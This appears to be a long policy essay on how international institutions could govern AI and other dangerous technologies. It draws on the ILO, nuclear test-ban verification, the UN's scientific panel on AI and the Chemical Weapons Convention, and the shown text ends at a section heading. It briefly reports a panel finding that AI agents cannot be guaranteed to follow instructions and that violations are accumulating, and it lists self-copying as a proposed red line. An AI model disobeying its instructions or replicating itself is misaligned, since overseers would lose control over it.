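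These safeguards are much less useful for a catastrophic technology. A convention on working hours benefits workers in the countries that ratify it, even if other countries don't. But countries that agree to limit a weapon may be in more danger than before if their main rival doesn't join them. The states whose restraint matters most would therefore insist on a veto, whatever share of the votes other groups had.

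Delegates can also defeat a proposal by abstaining. An ILO vote is void unless the votes for and against add up to at least half the number of delegates attending. In June 2005 a convention on work in fishing got 288 votes in favour and 8 against, one short of the quorum of 297, so it would have passed if one more delegate had voted, even against it. ICSF's *A lost opportunity* (2005), a report from an organisation that supports fishworkers, lists among the abstainers employers from rich and poor countries and the governments of China, India, Japan and the United States.

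ICSF wanted the convention and regarded the abstentions as a deliberate tactic, though it acknowledged that some governments had their own objections, such as Japan's objection to the new rules on crew accommodation. The conference adopted a fishing convention two years later by 437 votes to 2, according to Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing Sector* (2007). So employers can't vote down a convention alone, but they can delay one by abstaining if enough governments also abstain. An institution that copies the ILO's design should count abstentions towards the quorum.

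Employers used their position differently in negotiating the ILO's newest convention, which covers work for digital platforms such as delivery apps. The conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, so employers can't have opposed the final text as a group. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes how employers' representatives and a few governments had argued for more flexible rules, while workers' representatives and most governments wanted stronger protection. The Nation's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* quotes the head of the employers' international organisation, who was pleased that each country could decide by its own laws who counts as an employee. This may have been a sensible compromise or a concession to win employers' support, and the final vote doesn't show which. Human Rights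 Watch had no vote but sent in proposals throughout the drafting.

Non-government groups can also act after a convention is in force. An association of employers or workers can report to the ILO that a member state isn't observing a convention it has ratified. The ILO's governing body may then ask the government for an explanation and publish the complaint if the answer is unsatisfactory. A complaint from a single conference delegate can lead to a commission of inquiry.

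Groups with a permanent role in an organisation can keep disputing what its texts mean. At the ILO, for example, employers' representatives challenged the supervisory experts' view that a long-standing convention protects the right to strike. La Hovary warned that the resulting crisis, then unresolved, could dramatically change the organisation's future.

### What governments usually allow

Few organisations go as far as the ILO. The best evidence on what governments usually allow comes from *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* by Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014). They studied 298 bodies, such as councils, committees and secretariats, belonging to 50 international organisations between 1950 and 2010. They chose the 50 by grouping a list of 182 organisations by subject and region and drawing at random from each group, so that the sample included obscure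 organisations as well as famous ones like the UN.

From treaties, rules of procedure and policy documents, they identified the formal arrangements for non-state actors, including companies, and scored four features of each. Depth is what participants may do. It runs from 0 for no access, through 1 for watching, 2 for separate meetings or consultation and 3 for making statements or working on projects, to 4 for a vote or the right to bring a legal complaint. Range is how many groups qualify, from 1 for a few named groups to 4 for anyone interested. Permanence is 1 for a standing right and 0.5 for access by invitation or for a single occasion. Codification is 1.5 for a right in a treaty, 1 for one in secondary rules and 0.5 for an official's decision. The score is then:

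(depth + range) × permanence × codification

Each body's score is the average across its arrangements. At the UN's Economic and Social Council, a resolution gives accredited groups a standing right to make statements, which scores (3 + 2) × 1 × 1 = 5. At the Asian Development Bank, a policy paper let accredited groups join a programme held alongside the governors' annual meeting but gave them no lasting right, which scores (2 + 2) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

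Adding depth (what groups may do) to range (which groups may take part) has a drawback for someone choosing roles, because letting a few named groups vote (4 + 1) gets the same score as letting anyone watch (1 + 4). Tallberg and colleagues also analysed depth and range separately, and most of their results held for both.

Access was fairly low until 1990 and then grew steadily, mostly because existing bodies changed their rules. By 2010, 208 of the bodies were at least partly open, and 32 of these offered the deepest kind of access. Another 86 were completely closed, including the executive board of the International Monetary Fund. The most common arrangement let participants speak or work on projects but set demanding conditions for admission. Governments seem to have been more willing to give a few chosen groups a substantial role than to give many groups a small one.

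How open a body was depended heavily on its function. Bodies that monitored and enforced compliance were the most open throughout the period, and bodies that made decisions were the least. In 2010 those that carried out policies came second, ahead of those that prepared them. By subject, bodies working on human rights were by far the most open, and those working on security and finance were the most closed. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) set up two bodies in the early 1990s, one for democratic institutions and human rights and the other for security cooperation. The human rights body was very open from the start, while the security body took many years to offer even limited access.

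Tallberg and colleagues then tested fifteen possible explanations in a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Bodies were more open when they dealt with rules that governments had strong incentives to break. After 1990, they were also more open when they ran programmes on the ground. The average level of democracy among an organisation's members had the largest positive effect, and work on security had a large negative effect. Access grew along with public discussion of participatory governance, which fits many scholars' view that bodies opened up because a belief that participation is right had spread. But large UN conferences open to outside groups had no detectable effect on bodies in the same field, and protests had little effect.

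Technical complexity made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that governments admit outsiders for their expertise. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that organisations create their own expert bodies instead. The International Whaling Commission, for example, has a scientific committee of experts from its member states. If that is the usual practice, scientists who want an independent role in a treaty can't rely on governments' need for expertise to get them one.

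Tallberg and colleagues had expected governments to guard monitoring closely, because it can expose them to sanctions, but the help outsiders could give seems to have mattered more. The openness of monitoring bodies looks encouraging for outsiders who want to help verify limits on weapons or AI, though some of it may be peculiar to human rights, where campaigners report abuses that governments deny. When the regression also controlled for each body's subject and region, the estimated effect of incentives to break the rules fell by more than a third, though it remained significant. Security bodies were still much more closed than others. The study also measured formal rights of access, whether or not anyone used them, and didn't test whether access made agreements work better.

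Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito (2016), in *Democratic Memberships in International Organizations*, examined why democracy matters so much to whether international organisations admit outsiders. By one estimate they cite, 56 percent of these organisations offered outsiders some access in 1990, and more than 90 percent did in 2010. They argue that democracies extend their domestic practices to international bodies, while autocracies resist because their domestic opponents could use an international body to bypass them. Democracies had more success in opening organisations where a majority could change the rules. Any serious agreement on AI would need both the United States and China, and if admitting outsiders required consensus, either country could block it. Governments that want outsiders admitted should therefore seek this during the main negotiation, while they still have concessions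 to offer in return.

These findings come from formal organisations, but much cooperation on security is informal. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, compiled data on informal intergovernmental organisations, in which senior state representatives meet regularly without a founding treaty. Their examples are the G20 and the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which states cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Squatrito and Sommerer (2025), in *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics*, studied outsiders' access to 94 such organisations. Some were open and others closed, and no single explanation fitted them all. The effects of the political drawbacks of admitting outsiders, the resources outsiders could offer and the institutional setting varied between subgroups. Cooperation that starts informally, like the US-China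 dialogue on AI, can therefore still be open to outsiders. But without a treaty to guarantee access, governments can withdraw it more easily.

### A hypothetical limit on AI training runs

Suppose governments want to agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation without an international inspectorate's approval. Training is the stage at which a developer computes a model's weights. A very large training run takes thousands of chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. No such agreement exists, and the roles below are one of several reasonable arrangements.

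| Group | While governments negotiate | While inspectors verify |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with the technology | Vote, and the right to refuse | Admit inspectors, enforce the limit at home, and vote on how to respond to violations |
| Governments without it | Vote | Report large computing centres on their territory, and vote on how to respond to violations |
| Scientists | Expert body | Delegated task of developing and testing methods of measurement |
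| Companies and their staff | Written consultation, and a seat in drafting for technical clauses only | Delegated task of keeping records and admitting inspectors, and for staff a protected way to report violations |
| Campaigners | Observer | Right to submit evidence and receive a reply |
| Exposed populations | Observer with a right to speak, besides their own government's vote | Right to complain and receive a reply |

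The companies' role changes most between the two stages. While governments negotiate, developers control the hazard and know a lot about it, but they don't yet have a rule to carry out. They could try to block the agreement by lobbying or by moving their work abroad, though the governments that host them can limit both by law. Developers therefore need a hearing on the whole text, but closer involvement only in clauses on matters such as how to record the computation used in a run. Once the agreement is in force, inspectors depend on developers because the records of a particular run may exist only in the developer's own systems.

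A delegated task is nominally the strongest role, and here it would go to developers, who have the clearest motive to cheat. The inspectorate should therefore give them duties but very little discretion, and let someone else judge whether a run was lawful. It should also check their records against information from other sources. For instance, chip makers could report how many chips they sold to a developer, so that inspectors could check whether the developer had declared them all.

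Giving developers a vote, as the ILO gives employers, would do little good and would make capture easier. Employers' votes at the ILO can help decide whether a text passes, but a limit on training would fail if either the United States or China refused it, however the developers voted.

Negotiation and inspection would raise different questions for scientists, and would often need different scientists. Negotiators need to know whether computation is a good measure of danger and roughly where to set the limit. Inspection teams need people who can examine a data centre and tell whether the logs are genuine. A scientist who does well on a panel reviewing the evidence may not have the skills to do this.

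Governments without the technology become more important to the agreement over time. They have little power to block the first version because they have no large training runs to stop. Once the agreement takes effect, however, any country outside it could attract a developer that wants to avoid inspection. If the advanced states had finished the text without these governments, they would then need help from the countries they had left out.

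Because a dangerous AI system could harm almost anyone, most people would have to rely on their own government, which is another reason to give every government a vote. Communities that an AI system has already harmed would be the most natural speakers. During verification, campaigners and members of the public could help by reporting signs of an undeclared data centre, such as new construction or unusual demand for power.

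Governments might well refuse them that role. The inspectorate would be a monitoring body, the most open kind in the study by Tallberg and colleagues, but it would also deal with security, one of the two most closed subjects in that study. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a similar mixture, which Weise's *Explaining the (Non-)Opening of IOs* describes as combining features of an expert organisation and a politicised one.

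The two stages would also overlap. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit would gradually let more dangerous models through, and somebody would have to lower it. Inspectors and developers would have the best evidence on how far to lower it, but doing so is a new decision about how strict the rule should be. Governments should therefore vote on it, with scientists reporting and developers giving their views in writing, as in the negotiating stage.

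## Including scientists

Scientists have usually taken part in the governance of dangerous technologies by drafting proposals for a government, meeting colleagues from a rival country, sitting on official technical bodies, or speaking out about their own employers' work. These roles differ most in whom the scientists answer to, and this difference largely explains why each has sometimes failed.

### Drafting the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

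In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee to work out an American policy on atomic energy, and the committee asked five consultants for a proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. Three others were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company, and the fifth was Oppenheimer. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Oppenheimer taught the others how atomic energy worked and then wrote most of the report, which the committee completed in March. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan needed a scientist because everyone else working on it knew little or nothing about the subject. This understates the knowledge of Monsanto's Charles Thomas, a chemist who had worked on the bomb project, but Oppenheimer did supply the idea the plan most depended on.

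The consultants wanted an international authority to do all the dangerous atomic work and leave the safe work to national governments, so they needed a way to separate the two. Oppenheimer proposed "denatured" fuel. Uranium and plutonium each exist in several forms, called isotopes, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differently in a bomb. Denaturing meant mixing fuel with another isotope of the same element, so that it would still run a power station but wouldn't explode. The consultants believed that no chemical process could separate the mixture again. The authority could then supply denatured fuel to any country and monitor its power stations fairly lightly.

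Dilution worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium that contains little of the explosive isotope can't be used to make a practical bomb, and nuclear inspectors still treat it as less sensitive. But a country with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution, and modern plants are much smaller and easier to hide than the ones the United States built during the Second World War. Diluted plutonium is harder to make into a bomb but can still explode. The US government disclosed in 1977 that it had tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

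The consultants based the plan on denaturing even though they warned that someone with enough equipment and skill could reverse it, and that new bomb designs might one day make it ineffective. Groves and several scientists criticised this reliance on denaturing soon after the report became public, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the drafters could plausibly have foreseen the problem. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among the five, so nobody else on the panel was well placed to challenge him. A second physicist whose job was to find faults might have challenged the idea before it became part of American policy. Some current proposals for verifying limits on AI depend just as heavily on one technical feature, the ability to track chips, and they need review by experts with that same job before governments negotiate over them.

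Politicians and diplomats complained instead that the scientists were naive. After meeting some of them in August 1946, the diplomat George Kennan reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in October 1945 at which Oppenheimer talked about having blood on his hands. The charge was only partly fair. The consultants relied heavily on cooperation between internationally minded scientists working for the new authority, and had no good answer to the distrust between the two governments. But atomic scientists had warned that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, which was much closer to the truth than Groves's estimate.

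The scientists' influence fell sharply once Truman appointed Baruch, who refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. They disliked the appointment, but it caught them unprepared. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the scientists' weak response to their distance from the president's inner circle. Oppenheimer also turned down an offer to be Baruch's scientific adviser, and so lost a chance to defend the plan from inside. A government that hires scientists to draft a proposal could avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand that the scientists will also advise the negotiators, and that the negotiators will explain any changes they make.

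Some scientists joined the UN talks as members of national delegations. A committee of these scientists, led by the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers, reported in the autumn of 1946 that it saw no technical reason to think control was impossible, and the Soviet scientists agreed. But this finding didn't help resolve the diplomats' arguments about the veto and the order of the steps.

### Unofficial meetings between rivals

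Scientists who aren't part of a government delegation can discuss ideas that officials can't openly consider. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The first conference took place two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which gave the series its name. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but he doesn't show how they influenced any of these agreements. He also edits the magazine of an institute that hosts similar meetings on AI, so he has some reason to favor the format.

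In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at an unofficial Pugwash meeting in London suggested putting sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory to record underground nuclear tests without foreign staff. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December, offering Kennedy three such stations along with two or three inspections a year.

The same negotiation also shows the danger of informal contacts. Khrushchev had gathered from private conversations with Americans that three inspections would be enough, and he was angry when Kennedy's government asked for more. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests. Go-betweens are useful because they can speak without committing anyone, but this also makes it easy for a listener to mistake a personal opinion for an offer. It helps if participants write down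 what they proposed and state plainly that no government has approved it.

Soviet participants in Pugwash were never fully independent, because their government decided who could travel. This made it harder to know whether they were giving their own opinions. But it also meant they could report to people with power, which probably made the meetings more useful than freer ones among scientists whom no government trusted.

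In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental campaign group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. By July, American seismologists were taking recordings near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests and wanted the United States to do the same, while the Reagan administration opposed a ban and doubted that anyone could verify one. The project gave seismologists new data on how well signals travelled through the rock around the Soviet site. It also showed that the Soviet government would let foreign instruments into the country, which many Americans had thought it would never do.

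The Soviet government agreed partly because the visitors made its call for a test ban look sincere. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions, and a campaign group had no means of insisting otherwise. The project was good evidence that monitoring was technically and politically possible, but it couldn't replace a treaty that gave inspectors a right to the data.

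The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the third meeting, in Venice in 2024, participants proposed an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and get states to adopt minimum measures, such as registering models. Developers would have to show that their systems wouldn't cross agreed "red lines", for example by copying themselves without human involvement or helping someone to build weapons of mass destruction. The group also wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

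Gardels hopes that a group of "disinterested scientists" can balance the companies and governments that are pushing AI forward. But some participants have worked for those companies, including a former president of Baidu, a Chinese technology company. Their experience makes the group better informed, but members should declare such ties rather than rely on a general reputation for independence. The group's influence is hard to show. It recommended incident reporting and contingency plans, and two years later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But rival governments have had hotlines since the 1960s, so the two countries could easily have thought of one themselves.

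Unofficial meetings can also bring together professions that rarely talk to each other. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 people at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. Some worked for AI companies, which may be the first to notice a new capability, and others were weapons experts, who can judge whether the capability creates a real threat. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where the two groups jointly decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Deciding together what to scrutinize seems sensible, but letting company staff help decide on limits is riskier, especially since Herzog and colleagues say the industry has often stopped short of restricting its most valuable models.

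### Whether experts spread the idea of arms control

Peter Haas defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that such a community had spread the idea of nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, he wrote, American scientists and strategists worked out how two enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. They first persuaded their own government, and the idea then reached the Soviet Union through official talks, publications and meetings such as Pugwash.

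The American scientists argued that if one country built defences against missiles, its rival would respond by building more missiles, which would leave both countries poorer and no safer. This was the hardest part of the idea to accept, because it seems obvious that being able to shoot down incoming missiles makes a country safer. They put the argument to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, without much success. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Johnson that missile defences were moral. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited them.

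This sequence fits Adler's account, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, and the United States was planning its own. Soviet records would count against Adler if they showed that leaders had decided because of cost, or before the American argument reached them. His account would also be weaker if officials who had never met Western experts changed their minds as quickly as those who had. It would be stronger if Soviet officials had used the new argument with each other in private, where they had no reason to try to impress foreigners.

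Another difficulty is that scientists disagreed, and governments could choose whom to believe. *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the three camps that the political scientist Robert Gilpin found among American atomic scientists. One wanted international control. Another accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union but was reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. A third, which included Edward Teller, thought an arms race was unavoidable until the political conflict behind it ended. The first major split came in 1949 and 1950 over the hydrogen bomb. The government's main scientific advisers on atomic energy opposed building it and Teller's side supported it. Truman approved it.

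Adler accepted that politicians select among ideas. But the more their choice depends on what they already want, the less the experts' persuasion explains it. In 1983 President Reagan announced a large missile defence programme, although many of the experts who had argued for the 1972 treaty were still arguing against such systems. Gilpin advised having scientists with opposing political views argue with each other. This is good advice for anyone choosing a panel, because a minister who hears only one camp may think that its policy follows from the science.

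### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists have also worked on verification from inside official negotiations, including on how to monitor a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed within two months on a worldwide network of about 170 land stations. They had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, which was too little evidence to support their agreement. By the following January, the United States had data from further tests and announced that the network would be less effective than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected a political manoeuvre and refused to reopen the question.

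The second attempt took twenty years. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would design an international exchange of seismic data. Governments chose the members, many of whom were seismologists. The conference did not let the group judge whether its system would be good enough to verify a test ban. That was partly a political question, and governments opposed to a ban could have used the question to stop the work.

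The group tested its designs on earthquakes, which are frequent and not secret. In 1984 stations in several dozen countries exchanged basic measurements. A larger trial in 1991 used full recordings of the ground's motion, and a third, which began in 1995, ran a prototype of the international data centre. The diplomats who negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 could therefore adopt a system that scientists had already tested. The network was still incomplete when North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but it detected the explosion, which was smaller than a kiloton.

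This is probably the best example of scientists helping with a treaty on nuclear weapons. Because each government had its own expert in the group, it had someone it trusted to explain the results. The group also kept working through years when governments weren't negotiating a ban. But it couldn't make governments want the treaty. The treaty still hasn't entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, haven't done so.

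A similar group could start work on AI before governments agree on any limit. It would have no natural equivalent of earthquakes to practise on, so researchers would have to stage undeclared training runs. For instance, they could ask several data centres to carry out a mix of declared and undeclared practice runs, then test whether inspectors could find the undeclared ones. Twenty years would be far too long, but such a trial need not take more than a few months.

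### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations now has an official scientific body on AI, though its job is to assess evidence, not to design inspections. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. The Assembly also asked for a balance of regions and of men and women. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them. However, the Assembly didn't list any interests that would disqualify a candidate, or require the UN to publish the disclosures.

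More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* explains that the UN's digital office, its education and science agency UNESCO, and the International Telecommunication Union reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026.

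The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the objections. The American delegate called the panel and the UN's new annual dialogue on AI a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, saying he had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a state-owned bank. Because there was a single vote on all 40 people, Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding support from the rest.

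The UN General Assembly let the Secretary-General appoint all 21 members of a panel on the effects of nuclear war. If the Assembly had voted on each name, rival governments might have blocked one another's scientists. Leaving the choice to the Secretary-General avoids a public fight over names, but the members lose the authority that comes from a large vote in their favour. A better safeguard for the AI panel would be to publish the members' interests and have an ethics officer decide who must stay out of which discussions.

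The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, four months after its first meeting. Its members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They found that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. They also concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel may be the most useful way for those countries to participate, since it gives them an assessment that no company or rival government wrote.

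The panel's caution may make it slow to warn of new dangers. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it with Bengio, said the panel includes a finding only when there is broad scientific consensus on it, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Yet the panel has warned that evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to act on it. A consensus rule makes that delay worse, because the newest risks are the last ones scientists agree on. The panel could publish a separate list of serious but disputed risks, with the arguments on each side. Publishing its rules for handling disagreement, as Britain asked it to do at the Assembly, would be a good start.

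Governments have also limited what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may do. It can't study military AI, so it can't assess the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. It may describe evidence but not recommend policies. The UN doesn't review the panel's findings, and panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the panel's work has depended on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in 2027. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the UN's dialogue on AI in May 2027, so governments may decide the panel's future soon after reading it.

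### Where the panel's members come from

Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion article by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, makes the strongest complaint about the panel's membership. It argues that more than two thirds of members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there, and that most studied at elite universities in North America and Europe. On this view, a country can appear to be represented even if its universities and laboratories have no part in the work.

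The article gives no data for these claims, and it wrongly says that the members come from 40 countries. The panel's list shows 37, because China, Germany and the United States have two members each. By listed nationality, 20 of the 40 members are from the North, even counting Israel, Russia, Singapore and South Korea as Northern. The figure of more than two thirds could be right only if at least seven of the other 20 also have a Northern nationality. The UN could settle the matter by publishing where each member studied, works and holds citizenship.

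The claim about education is more plausible. According to the panel's report, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, so people who want to work on the most advanced systems often go abroad. Choosing members for outstanding expertise will therefore favour those who left. They may still know their home countries well, but they are less likely to know how a ministry or hospital there would cope with a new AI system. The panel could partly make up for this by including researchers based in poorer countries in its working groups and paying for their time.

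The article also interprets the many absences from the Assembly's vote, especially among small island and African states, as a sign of quiet dissatisfaction, but absence alone is weak evidence of what a government thinks of the panel. Of the 193 members, 121 voted or abstained and 72 took no part. Some of the 72 may have been protesting, but small missions can't attend everything, and countries that fall too far behind on their UN dues lose their vote.

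### Two reports on the same technology

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned an older counterpart to the UN panel, now called the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that more than 100 experts contributed to this latest edition, which came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

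| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Who writes | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts under a chair |
| What governments do | Nominate candidates, vote on the list and question the co-chairs | Nominate advisers |
| What it covers | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
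| Who decides the content | The members, by broad consensus | The independent experts |

The Safety Report can go deeper into catastrophic risks because it covers less. The UN panel has a better claim to address every country, including those more worried about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as two fully independent findings.

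Before the UN had decided what to do, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommended having two reports. The UN's would resemble those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it harder for those governments to dismiss the result. The UN instead created a body in which scientists alone decide the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a body might weaken the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

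Their warning has some merit, since the United States, where much of the most advanced AI is made, voted against the panel's appointment. But an IPCC report takes five to seven years, so a similar process that began in 2026 would finish between 2031 and 2033, when the AI systems it described would no longer be in use. Line-by-line approval by governments can also weaken the findings, and critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of compromise. A quicker way to involve governments is to invite their comments and publish any disagreement. The Safety Report did this in its 2024 interim edition, which recorded the Irish representative's concern that its tone was "excessively negative".

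Neither group can make a company hand over its data. The UN panel's task is to review existing research. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Safety Report had no way to use confidential information, although companies held much of the newest evidence. Scientists outside the companies can therefore give governments a careful account of the public evidence, but they may miss something that company staff already know.

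### Employees who speak out

In June 1945, a committee of scientists on the atomic bomb project, led by the physicist James Franck in Chicago, urged the Secretary of War to demonstrate the bomb on a barren island before using it on Japan, and to seek an international agreement with effective controls. Seven people signed their report, known as the Franck Report. FAS's essay gives the number as seventy, which is how many signed a separate petition that the physicist Leo Szilard circulated the following month. The government followed neither document, and wartime secrecy kept the scientists from taking their case to the public.

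Employees of AI companies can address the public more easily, though they risk their jobs and may have signed confidentiality agreements. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for protection when they raised safety concerns. AI company employees spoke out again in July 2026 with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose title refers to the speed at which companies develop their most capable models. That September, laboratory staff helped write a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can do AI research would produce better successors at an accelerating rate.

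A letter shows that people close to the work are worried enough to sign it, but not that they are right. The number of signatures means little unless readers know how many colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign. A paper, by contrast, sets out an argument that others can check. If the argument uses only public data, it matters little that some of its authors work for a laboratory. If the argument relies on what they have seen at work, outsiders need a way to examine that evidence before giving it much weight.

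Employees may also have a financial interest in what they say. Many own shares in the company, and a prediction that AI will soon become extremely powerful could make those shares more valuable. A warning is more persuasive when it goes against the author's interests, for example by supporting a rule that would delay the company's next model, than when it repeats the company's position. Signatories should therefore declare their shareholdings, much as members of the UN panel declare their interests.

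Governments could ask the signatories, privately and with legal protection, which experiments or incidents they had in mind, and then require the company to produce the records. This would not require giving the signatories a seat in negotiations. Officials would have to act quickly, because employees who leave lose access to current results and their knowledge soon goes out of date.

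## Including industries that will be inspected: chemical, biological and nuclear

Arms-control treaties hardly affected private industry before the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty visited a fairly small number of civilian nuclear plants, and a US-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 let Soviet teams into two American factories. The chemical treaty went much further because nearly every chemical used to make weapons also has ordinary uses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that a single chemical step turns into mustard gas. Moss's *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2001) reports that Iraq received some 500 tons of it in 1983 and used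 the resulting gas against Iran and the Kurds.

### Why American chemical companies changed sides

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War. It then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons, and the United States didn't ratify the protocol until 1975. But in 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of the country's production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on the weapons themselves.

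The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the change. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They would rather help write a treaty than have one imposed on them. They also expected the public to think better of them for supporting a ban, and much worse for opposing one.

There is good evidence that public image mattered. Protests over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had damaged the chemical industry's reputation, and in 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for a new nerve-gas weapon. Occidental's reputation was already poor because of Love Canal, where a subsidiary had buried toxic waste under what became a housing estate. Refusing the sale did not affect the treaty's inspection rules,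 so reputation is the more likely motive.

Fear of worse rules explains the timing of the industry's involvement better than concern for its image does. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) points out that the association had supported a ban since 1978, but the industry took little interest in the talks until they sped up in 1986 and 1987. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, and two months later the association's board adopted a formal policy. The board backed the treaty, which could have been enough if companies cared only about their image, but it also urged the US government to protect commercial secrets and opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants.

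The third explanation is market access. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American exporters would have suffered if the United States hadn't joined. This can't explain a decision made in 1978, when no such clause existed, but it gave the companies a strong reason to campaign for ratification in 1997. The three motives probably mattered at different times. Concern for their image kept the companies from opposing a ban, and they went to Geneva, where governments were negotiating the ban, because they expected to be inspected.

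### The Canberra conference

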